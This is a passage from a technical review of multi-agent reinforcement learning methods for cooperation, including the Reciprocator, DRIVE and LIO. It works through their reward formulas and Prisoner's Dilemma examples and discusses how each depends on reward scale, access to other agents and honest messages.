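Gemp and colleagues report better outcomes for each agent and for the whole group in several dilemmas, including a Prisoner's Dilemma and a traffic network with Braess's paradox, where adding a road makes everyone's journey slower. The improvement for each agent matters if the agents have different owners, because an owner may reject rewards that make their own agent worse off.

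### Returning good and bad influence

A prosocial reward leaves an agent open to exploitation, which Lerer and Peysakhovich addressed by having the agent switch between a cooperative and a defecting policy. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* builds a similar response into the reward. Its agent, the Reciprocator, keeps a running balance of how much its partner has helped or harmed it and gets an extra reward for responding in kind.

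The influence of one agent's action on another is the difference between the other's expected return after that action and its average expected return over all the actions the first agent might have taken. Let I_in(t) be the partner's influence on the Reciprocator at step t, and I_out(t) the Reciprocator's influence on its partner. The balance is

B(t) = B(t − 1) + I_in(t) − I_out(t)

and the extra reward is

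B(t − 1) · I_out(t)

A negative balance means the partner has done more harm than good, so harming the partner earns a positive reward. The last term brings the balance back toward zero, so a single offence doesn't lead to endless punishment.

When a player in Coins takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2 points. Suppose the partner takes such a coin half the time when it has the chance. The Reciprocator's expected loss is then 1 point, so the partner's influence is −1 if it takes the coin and +1 if it leaves it. The partner takes it, and the balance falls from 0 to −1. The Reciprocator then has the chance to take one of its partner's coins, and it also takes such coins half the time. Taking the coin earns it an extra reward of (−1) × (−1) = 1, and leaving it earns −1. If it takes the coin and the partner does nothing else, the balance returns to 0.

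The Reciprocator compares its partner's behaviour with what the partner usually does, so unlike Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent, it doesn't need a cooperative policy as a standard. A partner that defects steadily could make defection seem normal, so the Reciprocator updates its estimates slowly and trains them on experience from many earlier episodes.

The study reports that Reciprocators led purely selfish learners to act in mutually beneficial ways in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma and Coins, and that Reciprocators resisted exploitation by agents designed to manipulate their opponents' learning. They are a better defense against exploitation than any fixed prosocial weight because their response depends on what the partner has done.

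The extra reward is the product of two reward estimates, so its size may cause problems in other environments. If every payoff in the game becomes ten times as large, the extra reward becomes a hundred times as large. Unless the designer rescales the extra reward, reciprocity then counts for ten times as much relative to the environment's own reward.

### When the reward scale changes

A new specification, a worn sensor or a shift in market prices can change the size of the rewards without changing who gains from defecting. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when such changes occur during training in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*. They argue that most methods in which agents reward or penalise each other depend on incentive amounts chosen for one reward scale.

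The arithmetic is simple for a fixed bonus. A bonus of 2 for cooperating is enough with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, but if every payoff triples to 9, 0, 12 and 3, defecting gains 3 and the same bonus is too small. Altmann and colleagues give a similar threshold for MATE, a method in which agents exchange tokens worth a fixed amount x:

x ≥ max(P − S, (T − R)/3)

For payoffs of −1, −3, 0 and −2, a token must be worth at least 1. If the payoffs are ten times as large, it must be worth at least 10. Altmann and colleagues note that several methods, including gifting, use a value of 1 without explaining why.

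In Altmann and colleagues' test on the Prisoner's Dilemma, LIO produced a lot of cooperation with the original payoffs but did much worse after a simple rescaling, even though learning its payments should give it an advantage. They attribute the drop to the link between the learned payments and the scale of the rewards. LIO's payments also have a ceiling, which Yang and colleagues set at 3 for this game. If the payoffs become more than three times as large, even the highest payment is less than a player gains by defecting.

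Inequity aversion also failed in the same test, but with both the original and the rescaled payoffs. The test therefore shows that it needs tuning, but gives no evidence that the change of scale caused the failure. In theory, an inequality penalty is robust to a uniform change of scale because it grows with the payoffs, and a prosocial weight is robust too. For both, the threshold for stable cooperation is (T − R)/(T − S), which stays the same if every payoff is multiplied by ten or increased by 5.

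It therefore matters whether shaping uses a fixed amount or a fixed proportion of the payoffs. A fixed amount stops working when the payoffs grow too large for it. A fixed proportion scales with the payoffs but can fail when they change relative to one another, as when only T rises. Even a suitable proportion doesn't guarantee that learning will succeed after a change of scale, because larger rewards also make an algorithm's updates larger.

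Altmann and colleagues' own method, DRIVE, sets the incentive from differences in reward. If an agent's latest result was at least as good as it expected, it sends its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour j replies with

Δ = (j's average reward so far in the episode) − (the reward it received in the message)

The sender adds the lowest reply to its own reward, and each neighbour subtracts the lowest difference it calculated from its own.

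Suppose one player exploits another throughout an episode, with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1. The exploiter sends a 4, and the victim, whose average is 0, replies with −4. The exploiter's learning reward becomes 4 − 4 = 0 and the victim's becomes 0 + 4 = 4, so the two have swapped payoffs. When both players do equally well, the difference is 0 and nothing changes. Provided that only the exploiter sends a message, the players learn from these payoffs:

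| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 4 |
| **Defect** | 0 | 1 |

Cooperation is now better whatever the partner does. This requires only that R exceed S and T exceed P, which is true of every Prisoner's Dilemma. The designer doesn't have to know the payoffs, and the result still holds if T or the scale of the payoffs changes.

A single defection has a milder effect. If the victim has earned close to 3 per round until then, it replies with about −1, which leaves the defector with about 3, roughly what it would have earned by cooperating. Using averages prevents a heavy penalty after one unlucky result, but it also means the penalty grows only if the exploitation continues.

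Altmann and colleagues report that DRIVE sustained cooperation in the rescaled Prisoner's Dilemma and in several sequential social dilemmas with changing rewards, where the other methods did not. Their analysis covers changes that affect all agents' rewards in the same way. If only one agent's sensor starts recording rewards as ten times larger, the reward differences between agents no longer show who is exploiting whom. An agent that receives less reward for reasons unrelated to exploitation, such as a bad position on the map, can also cause its neighbours to lose reward.

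### Access, manipulation and what stays fixed

All these methods still leave the designer with numbers and rules to choose before training.

| Method | What changes during training | What it needs to know | What the designer fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | payment for each outcome | players' policies, learning steps and payoffs | largest payment, cost weight |
| Gifting | when agents give | who is in range | size of a gift, budget rule |
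| LIO | payment for each action | others' actions, rewards and learning rule | largest payment, cost weight |
| Peer evaluation | evaluation of each step | evaluations from peers | weight of evaluations, who counts as a peer |
| Reciprocator | balance with each partner | full state, everyone's actions and rewards | reward formula, pace of updates |
| DRIVE | size of each adjustment | neighbours' rewards and averages | exchange rule, who counts as a neighbour |

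Some of the fixed settings still require the knowledge that adaptive rewards were meant to make unnecessary. Yang and colleagues chose the largest payment for each game so that it could outweigh any cost of cooperating, so they had to know roughly how high that cost was. They also found LIO sensitive to the weight on the cost of payments. If the weight is too high, payments fall to zero before agents learn what they can achieve, and if it is zero, agents may make payments that achieve nothing. Hostallero and colleagues had less tuning to do, because any evaluation weight of 1 or slightly more worked about equally well in their gem game.

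Access to other agents is a bigger obstacle when the agents have different owners. In their basic forms, both the planner and LIO require the other agents' policies and a model of how they learn. Baumann and colleagues acknowledged that agents may have reason to hide this information from an adversary. They proposed inferring the policies from the agents' actions but left testing this to future work. Yang and colleagues built a version of LIO that does this. It solved Escape Room with two and three agents, though more slowly than the original, and still needed the other agents' observations and rewards.

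The Reciprocator study gives reasons to doubt that this approach will work with modern learning algorithms, which adjust their step sizes automatically, learn from stored experiences in random order and optimise additional goals. A giver that models its partner as a simple gradient learner may then predict the wrong update. The Reciprocator doesn't need a model of its partner's learning rule or a way to give its partner rewards, but it must be able to see everyone's rewards.

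Rewards from other agents also have to reach the recipient's learning algorithm. LIO's recipients can't refuse these rewards, and they value them the same as rewards from the environment. A designer who cares only about the environment's reward has little reason to build an agent that accepts rewards from others, especially since that agent can end up losing environment reward by pulling a lever. Yang and colleagues leave open how to prevent an agent from exploiting others through its incentive function. They suggest drawing on research into reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that determines its reward.

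Peer evaluation and DRIVE depend on honest messages, as Mataric's robots did. In DRIVE, a neighbour that understates its average by 1 can raise its own learning reward by 1 and lower the sender's by the same amount. In peer evaluation, an agent could send a large negative evaluation whenever another agent picks an apple, teaching it to stay away from the orchard. If each agent instead computes a fixed penalty itself from rewards it can observe, its rivals cannot change its learning reward by sending false messages.

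Methods in which agents change each other's payoffs also have less theoretical support than changing potentials, which leave a game's equilibria in place. With these methods, the equilibria change while the agents are learning to reach them. Yang and colleagues prove convergence for the Prisoner's Dilemma but describe the general case as an open problem. Altmann and colleagues prove that DRIVE makes cooperation the better choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but not that the agents will learn to choose it.
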